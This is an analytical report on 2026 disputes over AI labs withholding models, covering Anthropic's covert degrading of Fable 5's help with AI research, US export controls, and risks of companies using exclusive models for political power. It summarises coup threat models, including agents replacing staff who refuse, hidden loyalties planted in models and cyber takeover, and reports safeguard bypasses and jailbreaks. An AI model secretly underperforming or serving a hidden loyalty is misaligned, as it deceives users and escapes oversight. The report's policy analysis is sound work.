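When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately kept a gap between what its staff and the public could use for AI research. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card that Fable 5 would give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Unlike the filters for hacking and biology, these limits would be invisible to users. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of its help, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings.

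Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's reasons for the limits. Anthropic said that recent models could speed up their own development, and that its terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. It said that enforcing this rule technically would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in a thousand. Very few organisations build frontier models, so a filter aimed precisely at Anthropic's rivals would also affect a share about this small.

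Protests against the hidden limits began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the limits "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought they strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that they would also hinder medical researchers whose work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease involves building AI.

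Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the limits visible. It would now pass flagged requests openly to Claude Opus 4.8 and give software developers a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, by its account, can be narrower and blocks fewer legitimate requests by mistake.

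That explains the secrecy, but paying customers can't correct for a worse answer if they don't know they are getting one. A researcher might abandon a good idea because Fable 5 had been giving deliberately poor advice. Making the limits visible solved this problem, but Anthropic's staff could still use the model for work that customers could not.

Anthropic also gave a national security reason. It did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is a reason to refuse some customers, but it doesn't explain why an American university or a rival American laboratory should get less help than Anthropic's own engineers.

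### Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had the safety logic backwards. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI development, Howard reasoned, the leading laboratory adds the most to it. Howard proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could use it for that purpose. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

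The proposed rule would reduce the leader's advantage. If everyone else worked at 1.5 times the leader's speed, a three-month lead would disappear in six months. But the frontier would still advance, because the leader could continue its research with its staff and older models. Once a rival overtook it, the rule would bind the rival instead, but the rival could use the previous leader's model, which would now be second-best and nearly as good. The rule would therefore slow progress noticeably only while one laboratory was far ahead.

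OpenAI's experience in August 2026 also suggests that research would continue. After the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the computing it devoted to training experiments on them fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers shifted computing to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. This shows how quickly a laboratory can redirect its computers, but not what happens when researchers lose an assistant, because the experiments were aimed at improving Astra.

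Anthropic's best reply, made in *When AI builds itself*, is that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up, and that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way outsiders could verify. The argument is reasonable, but any leader could make it, and it depends on the leader being more careful than its rivals. Howard's rule would also be hard to enforce, because a withheld model doesn't appear in any public ranking.

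### Mathematics and other sciences

Exclusive use can also put a company ahead of scientists who have no interest in building AI. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. In November, Anthropic's mathematician used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

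The public gains a lot from such results because anyone can use a published theorem, and mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, which promotes this kind of checking. A company that used its model in secret and published nothing would deny the public these benefits.

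The benefit of exclusive use should be measured against what mathematicians would have done if they had had the model too. If the public gets an equally good model three months later and somebody uses it to find the same proof, exclusive use has given the world the proof three months early, which is a small gain for a problem that had been open for 167 years. The company and its staff, however, get all the credit for being first, and a mathematician who has spent years on the problem may lose the chance to solve it.

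A clearer drawback of exclusive access is that the company alone chooses which problems to try. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If one prompt was often enough, many other mathematicians could easily have put their own questions to the model if they had had access. An obscure question that matters to a few specialists is less likely to get onto a company's list than a famous one that will make the news.

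Companies probably have the least reason to keep results secret in mathematics, since a theorem is hard to sell and makes good publicity. A promising drug or a new battery material is worth more if competitors don't know about it. A company with exclusive use of the best model could patent what it found or sell it to one partner, and nobody outside would know which diseases its staff had decided not to work on.

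## Could exclusive use give a company's leaders political power?

If only one company can use the best model, its leaders could use it for political ends. They could ask it how to defeat a bill, win over a minister or read an opponent's email. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that such use might end with a small group taking over a government. They wrote for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, studied the same danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Both reports appeared in April 2025 and mostly concern models far more capable than those of the time.

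### Influence and seizure

Businesses lobby, brief ministers and campaign for policies, which is ordinary influence in a democracy as long as it is lawful and opponents can see and answer it. A group seizes power illegitimately when it takes or keeps control of a government by force, fraud or secret interference. Some cases fall in between, because a company can lawfully acquire power that nobody authorised and that the people affected can't challenge.

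| Mechanism | Ordinary influence | Illegitimate seizure |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour | Agents write briefings for legislators | Agents carry out an illegal order that staff would have refused |
| Strategic advice | A model improves a lobbying campaign | A model plans how to get round a court or an election |
| Persuasion | A company argues openly for a policy | A chatbot secretly steers voters |
| Cyber capability | A company sells defences to a ministry | A company disables military or government systems |
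| Control of access | A company picks its customers | A company withholds a vital defence until a government gives way |

AI companies lobby and choose their customers, but no public evidence shows their leaders doing anything in the right-hand column, so those entries are hypothetical.

### Replacing people who might refuse

A coup normally needs many people, and any of them can refuse to take part or warn others. If each participant independently had a 5% chance of exposing the plan, a plan that needed 100 people would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needed ten would have about a 60% chance. Replacing most of the participants with AI agents therefore makes secrecy much more likely, even if the remaining people are no more loyal than before.

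Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about governments. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and being able to replace those people with AI would remove that restraint. Stix and colleagues apply this to companies. Employees who object to a policy can strike or resign, but a company could train its AI agents not to.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so models don't always obey. But a company's leaders might be able to use a version without safeguards, like the "helpful only" models that Anthropic makes for testing, or retrain a model that refused. Copies of one model also share their training, so if one copy follows an order, most of the others may too. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack went ahead without them.

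AI already does work on a large scale. By August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were running for about three working days for every day its researchers worked. But those agents write software and run experiments. To take over a state, a company would still need armed people or control of machines that could replace them. Stix and colleagues think the danger becomes acute once a government has built AI deeply into its armed forces. Someone who controlled the AI might then use it to make military systems follow illegal orders.

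Davidson and colleagues also describe two dangers that don't depend on withholding a model. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the institution they run, or someone could hide such a loyalty in a model that appears to serve everyone. A hidden loyalty would do more damage in a model that armies and ministries had bought than in one used only inside the company. Public release therefore doesn't remove this risk, although it lets outsiders look for the loyalty.

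### Advice and persuasion

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, expects staff with access to a very advanced model to ask it about everything. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he lists requests that the company's departments might make. The legal team would want help with lawsuits, the security team would want to find employees who leak, and the communications team would want to beat the company's critics. None of these requests amounts to seizing power, and most companies already pay people to do such work. But critics with older models would be at a growing disadvantage without knowing why.

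Stix and colleagues describe how a company could gain political power without anyone intending it. A government might come to rely on the company's "oracular" internal model for important decisions, until the company's advice mattered more than that of elected institutions. There are already small signs of dependence. After its dispute with the US government in June 2026, described below, Anthropic promised to place technical staff alongside government evaluators and to provide computing power for government testing. This probably improves the tests, but it also means the government relies on a company to help judge its own products.

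The advantage from a withheld model's advice depends on how much better the model is than the best one an opponent can buy. Nobody has published a test of models' political judgement that could be used to estimate that difference.

The evidence on persuasion is better, since researchers have found that conversations with AI can shift people's political views. Stix and colleagues imagine a small group using its company's internal model to write persuasive material, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and manipulate a whole population.

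Even a small effect could decide a close election if a company reached enough voters. If half of voters use a chatbot that raises a candidate's support among them by one percentage point, the candidate gains half a point overall. In a two-candidate race, the opponent loses the same half point, so the margin changes by one point.

A company that wanted to gain political power through persuasion would need a popular chatbot more than a secret model. OpenAI already has more than a billion weekly users. Exclusive use of a model would add to a company's power only if that model were much more persuasive than those its opponents could use.

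### Cyber capability

A model that can break into networks could help its owner read a politician's messages, steal a regulator's files or, in the extreme case, disable the forces that would resist a coup. Stix and colleagues include a cyberattack of this last kind among the ways a small group might seize power. The group could take over automated military systems, or slow a government's response until resistance was impossible.

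GPT-6.2 Astra reliably broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which suggests that a company's leaders could use such a model for espionage. The result is much weaker evidence that they could disable an army, because military networks are larger and have staff watching them.

The two activities in the table also differ legally, since selling cyber defences to a ministry is ordinary business and breaking into one is a crime. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That might deter an executive who feared being caught, but prosecutors would have to discover the attack and trace it to a model the company might not have disclosed.

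### Choosing who gets protected

Companies have already exercised one form of political power by deciding who may use a model. Anthropic selected the organisations that received Mythos Preview in April 2026. All eleven partners it named at the launch of Project Glasswing were based in the United States. They could look for flaws in their own systems before most attackers had a comparable model, while a foreign electricity company or a small country's health service could not.

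In June, Anthropic extended the programme to organisations in more than fifteen countries, and it again chose which ones. Governments spy on one another through software flaws, so deciding which countries' banks and power grids could find their own flaws first had geopolitical effects. States usually make decisions like this themselves, for example when they license arms exports, but no legislature had authorised Anthropic to make this one.

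In Anthropic's defence, somebody had to choose quickly, and the company understood the model better than any government did. Many of the first partners make software used worldwide, so their repairs also protected organisations outside the programme. Nothing suggests that Anthropic asked for political favours in return for access.

A sensible choice can still be an illegitimate exercise of power. Legitimate power has to be properly authorised, limited, open to challenge and answerable to those it affects. An excluded hospital could ask Anthropic to reconsider, but it couldn't vote the company out. The demand for places also shows Anthropic's leverage. The board of at least one Asian bank wanted to know how to get in.

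### The US government takes over

By the end of June, the US government was making part of that choice. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before other trusted partners received them. The government would also help select those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order stated that this part did not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval requirement for new models.

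| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models for every customer |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain partners from the controls on Mythos 5; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
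| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 goes on public release |

The 12 June directive barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

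The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker publicly available models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly blocked ordinary programming requests more often.

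Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. But if its comparison is right, the directive did little to limit attackers, who could find the same flaws with other models.

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before the interruption, which lasted 19 days. For models of this class, the gap between internal and public access was 105 days up to the first sale. It is 124 days with the interruption added, and 127 days when counted to the date of lasting access.

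### The legal basis

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds for the directive. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

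Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. A regulation about particular countries' intelligence services was also an odd basis for excluding every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepted, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department's security concern some factual support.

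Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government's power could therefore be challenged in a way that Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners could not. But the government had not published its directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that such letters are normally private, though no earlier one had been so broad.

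Secrecy also made the government's motives hard to judge. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Lutnick may have meant only that the model was now harder to misuse. But "alignment" could also include supporting the government's policies, and outsiders had no published standard they could use to rule out such a demand.

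### Voluntary restriction

The US government restricted GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to limit its release, without issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy.

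OpenAI agreed to begin with about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman had told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this to become the long-term practice, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and others.

After the Commerce Department's specialists did more testing, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on releases.

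The official may have been right in a narrow legal sense, since OpenAI could have refused. But the government made the request less than two weeks after forcing a competitor's products off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary licensing system.

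The government finalised its framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. Conner (2026) also asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that some sharing continues.

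PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. If a political office can influence its findings, a president could delay one company's model and speed up another's while appearing to follow technical advice.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions in return for approval. Early demands might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what models are allowed to say. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised earlier access for government testers and faster warnings when someone bypasses its safeguards. Those commitments are reasonable and serve the public, but no published rules limit what officials may ask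 for, so companies have little protection against worse demands. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation would bind future administrations as well as this one.

An elected government has a much stronger claim than a company to decide who receives a dangerous technology. But in the summer of 2026 the government made those decisions through private letters and unpublished criteria, so the public could not properly hold it to account either.

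### Kokotajlo on secrecy

Kokotajlo's 2025 essay had predicted that the White House would become involved, but in a different way. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kokotajlo defines as a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after developing it, and expected them to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to speed up their research.

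Leaders would have several reasons for secrecy. They would fear a public backlash and would not want to spur on their competitors. They might also worry that someone would shut the project down. Kokotajlo compares them with the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid their work from Congress partly because they feared losing funding.

Kokotajlo argues that the same leaders would tell the White House even if they cared only about their own power. If they hid the project from the president and an employee revealed it, the president might be alarmed and stop it. A president who already knew about the project, and had agreed that China must not get the technology, would be more likely to regard the employee as a traitor. The White House could also help prevent or discredit leaks, and it would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might talk. A few dozen people would then judge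 whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide how to use it.

Kokotajlo once thought the best protection was for well-meaning developers to build AGI first. The essay explains that Kokotajlo no longer thinks so because the pressure on developers would tempt even good people to abuse their power. For example, developers who had taken reckless risks might fear prosecution if they gave up control, so they would ask the AI how to avoid a trial. They could take each further step to protect themselves without ever having planned to seize power.

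Kokotajlo also used to believe that openness would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race as hard as they can anyway. Foreign spies would probably discover the project even if the American public didn't. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress knew nothing about it. Kokotajlo therefore wants the public to know what the best internal models can do, but still wants to keep the weights from terrorists.

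The first commenter on the essay objects that disclosure would only change who held the power, because whoever chooses the goals of an overwhelmingly powerful AI controls the outcome. In the commenter's view, developers who promise to make it serve humanity still have all the power and are only promising to use it well. If they tell the president, power passes to the president, and if they tell everyone, the government will notice and take control. The commenter adds that no existing procedure can reliably turn a whole population's wishes into instructions for such a system.

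This reply is convincing if the AI is so powerful that whoever controls it can ignore everyone else. With a weaker model, disclosure still gives courts, legislators and competitors time to act. The events of 2026 fit the case of a weaker model better.

Kokotajlo's prediction has been only moderately accurate so far. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using an early version, sooner than the essay's guess, and published a long account of the model's dangers. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before releasing it, but the White House restricted the model instead of helping to hide it. Neither model was AGI, however, so the companies' leaders had less to hide. The unpublished framework is closer to what Kokotajlo feared, because companies and officials can read rules that the public can't.

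The same events partly support the commenter. Anthropic told the public about its model, and two months later the government was deciding who could use the next version. But the government was reacting to the Amazon report, and disclosure alone may not have led it to act. Public knowledge also let a customer sue and policy groups of different political leanings criticise the government, which they could not have done if Anthropic had told only the president.

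### What stands in the way

Competition currently offers the best protection against a seizure of power by one company. OpenAI had a comparable model on the market the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A company whose rivals have nearly equal models can't expect an overwhelming advantage in persuasion or hacking, since its opponents can use those models to answer its arguments and defend their networks. This protection would weaken if one developer could use its research lead to widen that lead, or if the leading companies all followed secret instructions from the same government.

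Open-weight models give opponents tools that no company can withdraw. In October, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, so opponents of a long influence campaign would eventually have similar technology. But someone could carry out a coup, or interfere in the last weeks of an election, well within six months. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the government's review plan would not apply to cheaper open models, so the protection these models offer may remain.

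The export controls showed that the US government can overpower an AI company. Within hours of receiving one letter, Anthropic cut off all its customers' access to its best models, even though it disagreed with the order. Yet the directive covered only foreign nationals, so nothing in its reported terms stopped Anthropic's American employees from using the models internally. For 19 days, the government's action reduced the public's access but left much of the company's own access untouched. Controlling what Anthropic could sell was different from controlling what its leaders could do with the models themselves.

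State power also offers no protection if the head of government takes part in the scheme. Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power. A president who controlled access to every leading model would be in a stronger position than any one company's chief executive.

Employees can refuse unlawful orders or tell outsiders what is happening. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios about unreleased models in November, so information still gets out. In 2018, protests by Google's staff helped end the company's work on Maven, a military AI project, and added to the pressure that led it to drop Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to need fewer people than Maven or Dragonfly did, and to divide them into teams that know little about one another's work.

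Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during the six weeks before its announcement, so many people knew what it could do. A company that gave its next model only to a few executives and researchers would have far fewer potential whistleblowers. Stix and colleagues build their main coup scenario around such a group. In it, the executives start with harmless uses and gradually begin using the model for personal ends, leaving few of the human intermediaries and paper trails that usually expose corporate abuse.

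## How can outsiders tell caution from private advantage?

Outsiders rarely learn why a company withheld a model, because the same decision can serve both safety and profit. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes an X user, Maja, who says Anthropic's difficulty is that actions taken out of sincere concern for safety can "look exactly like the actions you'd take to entrench your own power".

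Anthropic's policy on storing customers' data would be the same whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more, so outsiders can't tell the main reason from the policy alone. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping records of all use for 30 days, even for businesses whose data it had promised not to store. It said it needed the records to stop people getting round the safeguards. Stratechery pointed out that such records are also very valuable for training the next model. Anthropic said it would not train on them, but it did nothing to prevent itself from changing its mind, such as storing them with another company.

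Even if outsiders knew that a company's leaders were sincere, they might not be able to tell whether caution or private advantage explained the decision to withhold a model. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings about danger, and that this belief makes it easier for them to adopt policies that also suit the business. People within a company can also support the same decision for different reasons. A security engineer may want to withhold a model for fear of attacks, while a finance director agrees because the data centres are full.

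The company also holds most of the evidence about the danger. Asawa and Gonzalez observe in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that AI companies make the detailed case for danger because few others can see what their models do. The companies may be honest, but the same case supports rules that would hold back their competitors. According to AI Directory, Anthropic did not fully share the test results behind its warning about Mythos Preview, so outside researchers could not easily confirm it. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought that the risk from AI-assisted hacking was real, but that the warning could have come months earlier or later.

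### Three suspicions about Mythos Preview

Some observers suspected that Anthropic was advertising. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, said the company's caution might be justified but had elements of a publicity stunt. It argued that Anthropic had little to lose by creating a buzz as long as its model outperformed the competition. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the delays that the US government requested in June, argued that across the industry, a product that officials consider too dangerous to release becomes more desirable when it goes on sale.

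The UK AI Security Institute's tests show that Anthropic did not invent the danger. Axios reported that Anthropic later found Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. But Anthropic could have withheld the model for publicity even if the danger was real. The release of Fable 5 two months later doesn't count against that theory, since Anthropic would need a product to sell after a publicity campaign, and Fable 5 cost twice as much as its Opus models. Anthropic's decision to keep the filters on hacking is better evidence in its favor, because they block paying security researchers. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to keep them, apart from fear of blame for an attack.

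Others suspected that Anthropic did not have enough computers to sell the model widely. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that this accusation had grown louder by May, partly because Claude had become unreliable and partly because outside analysis suggested that Mythos Preview was less of an advance than Anthropic had implied. Anthropic replied that its only motive was safety.

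It is hard to accept that Anthropic withheld Mythos purely for safety, because a draft announcement it accidentally made public gave another reason. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, the draft described Mythos as very expensive to run and said Anthropic would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and its servers were failing to keep up with demand.

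Anthropic's next steps partly fit this explanation. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 went on sale at around half the price of Mythos Preview, which suggests the model had become cheaper to run. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that large new computing deals made the June release possible.

But a shortage of computers can't explain which requests Fable 5 refuses. An answer about hacking takes about as much computing as an equally long answer about gardening, and Anthropic blocks only the hacking answer. Limited computing capacity may therefore explain part of the two-month delay, while concern about misuse explains which requests remained blocked afterwards.

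The remaining suspicion is that Anthropic wanted to stop rivals from copying the model. A Chinese commentator quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* warned that once companies stop offering their best models publicly, competitors that are behind won't be able to distil them and will struggle even to learn how they work. Preventing this would benefit Anthropic commercially, but the company also defends it on security grounds, arguing that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up for the advanced chips that US export controls deny them.

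Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public, which gave others a chance to distill it, so preventing distillation can't have been the company's overriding aim. However, nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it would have released the model in June without the filter against distillation.

### What makes a test useful

Outsiders can at least observe what a company does. The five tests below draw on arguments that critics and the companies have published, but this particular set of tests is original to this report. Nobody has tried them on a case where the true motive later became known.

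A test of motive helps only if cautious and self-interested companies tend to act differently under it. Suppose an outsider thinks the two motives are equally likely. If both kinds of company would withhold a dangerous model, the outsider learns nothing about motive from that decision. But suppose 80% of cautious companies would also restrict their own use of the model, and only 20% of self-interested ones would. When the outsider sees such a restriction, the chance that the company is cautious rises from 50% to 80%.

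These percentages are invented, and they could change once companies know what outsiders are looking for. If 60% of self-interested companies imposed the restriction just to look cautious, seeing it would raise the estimate only to 57%. A test is therefore most reliable when a self-interested company would have to give up a lot to pass it.

### Does the company limit its own use?

This question follows from the AI Futures Notes argument that a company should not delay a release unless it also slows its internal use. One critic quoted by Transformer was blunter after the launch of Fable 5, saying that Anthropic "didn’t mean pause AI research, they meant pause your AI research".

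One test is whether the restriction burdens the developer as well as everyone else. This test is most informative when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, because a deceptive model can deceive employees too. It is less informative when the danger is misuse, because a company may reasonably trust its own engineers with a hacking tool that it would not give to strangers.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is an example of such a limit. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept many other tasks involving Astra on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, moving safety and alignment work first. According to OpenAI's later account, it restarted the large training run it had paused on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. Some continued internal use is compatible with caution, because a company that stopped all of it would also stop the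 research that might make the model safe.

A company can also pass this test by pausing work it hardly needs. OpenAI's researchers moved most of the affected computing to other models, so the pause set them back less than it first appeared to.

### Does the restriction cover only the dangerous ability?

If a model is dangerous because it can hack, its developer has no obvious safety reason to stop people using it to translate a novel. A restriction that goes far beyond the stated danger suggests that the developer has another reason, or that it can't yet separate the dangerous ability from the model's other abilities.

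The second explanation is often true. Filters take time to build, and they can fail. Transformer reported that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours, and within a few days were close to a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all blocked requests. A cautious company might respond to that result by withholding the whole model. In other cases the dangerous part can't be separated from the rest of the model. If a model deceives people while doing ordinary work, there is no particular subject to block.

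A narrow restriction can look harmless and still give a company an advantage if it falls on exactly the customers the company wants to hold back. Anthropic's limits on AI research in Fable 5 affected very little traffic, but that traffic included the work a rival would most want to do.

### Is there a stated condition for ending it?

If a company says what would have to change before it releases a model, outsiders can hold it to that condition. Otherwise, a temporary precaution can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, but warns that less scrupulous companies could use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers they receive.

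Anthropic said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. But it did not publish a way to measure "sufficient", and it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It released Fable 5 only a week after writing that it knew of no such safeguards, and the speed of the UK institute's jailbreak makes the release look hasty.

Meeting a release condition early may be a sign of commercial pressure, and a late release may be a sign of care. A fixed date would be easier to check, but the danger may not have passed by then. A release condition works best as a test when it is measurable and someone other than the developer measures it.

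### Does the company bear a real cost?

A company is more believable when following its stated principles costs it a lot of money. If Anthropic had little to lose, as the DeepLearning.AI article argued, its restraint with Mythos Preview is weak evidence of caution.

Anthropic's visible spending on Mythos Preview was modest. The $100 million in credits it offered its cybersecurity partners equalled about two days' sales at the February rate of about $52 million a day. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million to provide, because they are valued at its own prices. The larger cost was the income it gave up by not selling the model to everyone else for 63 days. But if Anthropic lacked the computers to serve those customers, it gave up much less than its list prices would suggest.

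A company can lose sales by delaying a release and still benefit, if its researchers use the model in the meantime to extend its lead. The lost sales are then partly an investment, so they don't prove that the company is being cautious. A company may also cancel a product to avoid lawsuits or angry customers, which is prudent but has little to do with protecting the public. A restriction that costs the company nothing can still be sincere, because a company deserves no extra credit for blocking dangerous requests in the most expensive way.

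### Can someone able to contradict the company check its evidence?

A company with a real danger to report has less to fear from an outside check than one that is exaggerating. But the evaluator must be free to publish unwelcome findings. Asawa and Gonzalez think existing outside evaluations fall short of this because AI companies still decide who gets access and when, what evaluators may examine, and how much of the result becomes public.

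A developer can have an honest reason for refusing to publish evidence. Anthropic could not describe thousands of unrepaired software flaws without helping attackers exploit them. Letting a government body or an expert bound by confidentiality see such evidence privately would address most of this concern.

Even a thorough evaluator can confirm that a model is good at hacking, but not that the company withheld it for that reason or restricted it by the right amount. For example, confirming that Mythos Preview was dangerous doesn't rule out that Anthropic also withheld it because it was short of computing power.

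### The four cases compared

"Not known" in the table means that no public evidence answers the question.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 limits on AI research | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company limit its own use? | Barely: staff used it widely after a 24-hour review | No | Not known | Not known |
| Does the restriction cover only the dangerous ability? | No, until Fable 5 replaced it with filters | Yes, but rivals need that ability most | No, because the problem was its general conduct | Not known |
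| Is there a stated condition for ending it? | Yes, but vague: sufficient safeguards | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Does the company bear a real cost? | Some, but less if computers were short | Little in lost sales | Yes, though perhaps not for long | Not known |
| Can someone able to contradict it check the evidence? | Partly: the UK institute tested its hacking ability | Partly: METR later studied AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Not known | Not known, though anyone can check the proofs |

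Adding up the answers to score each case would be a mistake. The two Anthropic cases have more failures partly because Anthropic published more about them, and a company that discloses nothing can't visibly fail any test. Treating "not known" as a pass would therefore reward secrecy.

For Mythos Preview, the answers support a mixed explanation. The danger was real, an outside body confirmed the main part of it, and Anthropic later narrowed the restriction to match, which are all signs of caution. But the company restricted its own staff very little, and the leaked draft shows that it also had a practical reason to wait. Anthropic might well have delayed the general release for either reason alone. If so, the question of which motive was the "true" one has no useful answer.

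The Fable 5 limits on AI research look most like private advantage. Anthropic gave up little by imposing them, and its own researchers continued to do the restricted work with the same models. Anthropic did offer a safety argument in the system card, which Stratechery quotes. It was concerned about speeding up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". METR's October assessment supports the claim that AI speeds up this research, but METR did not test whether Anthropic is safer than the developers it holds back.

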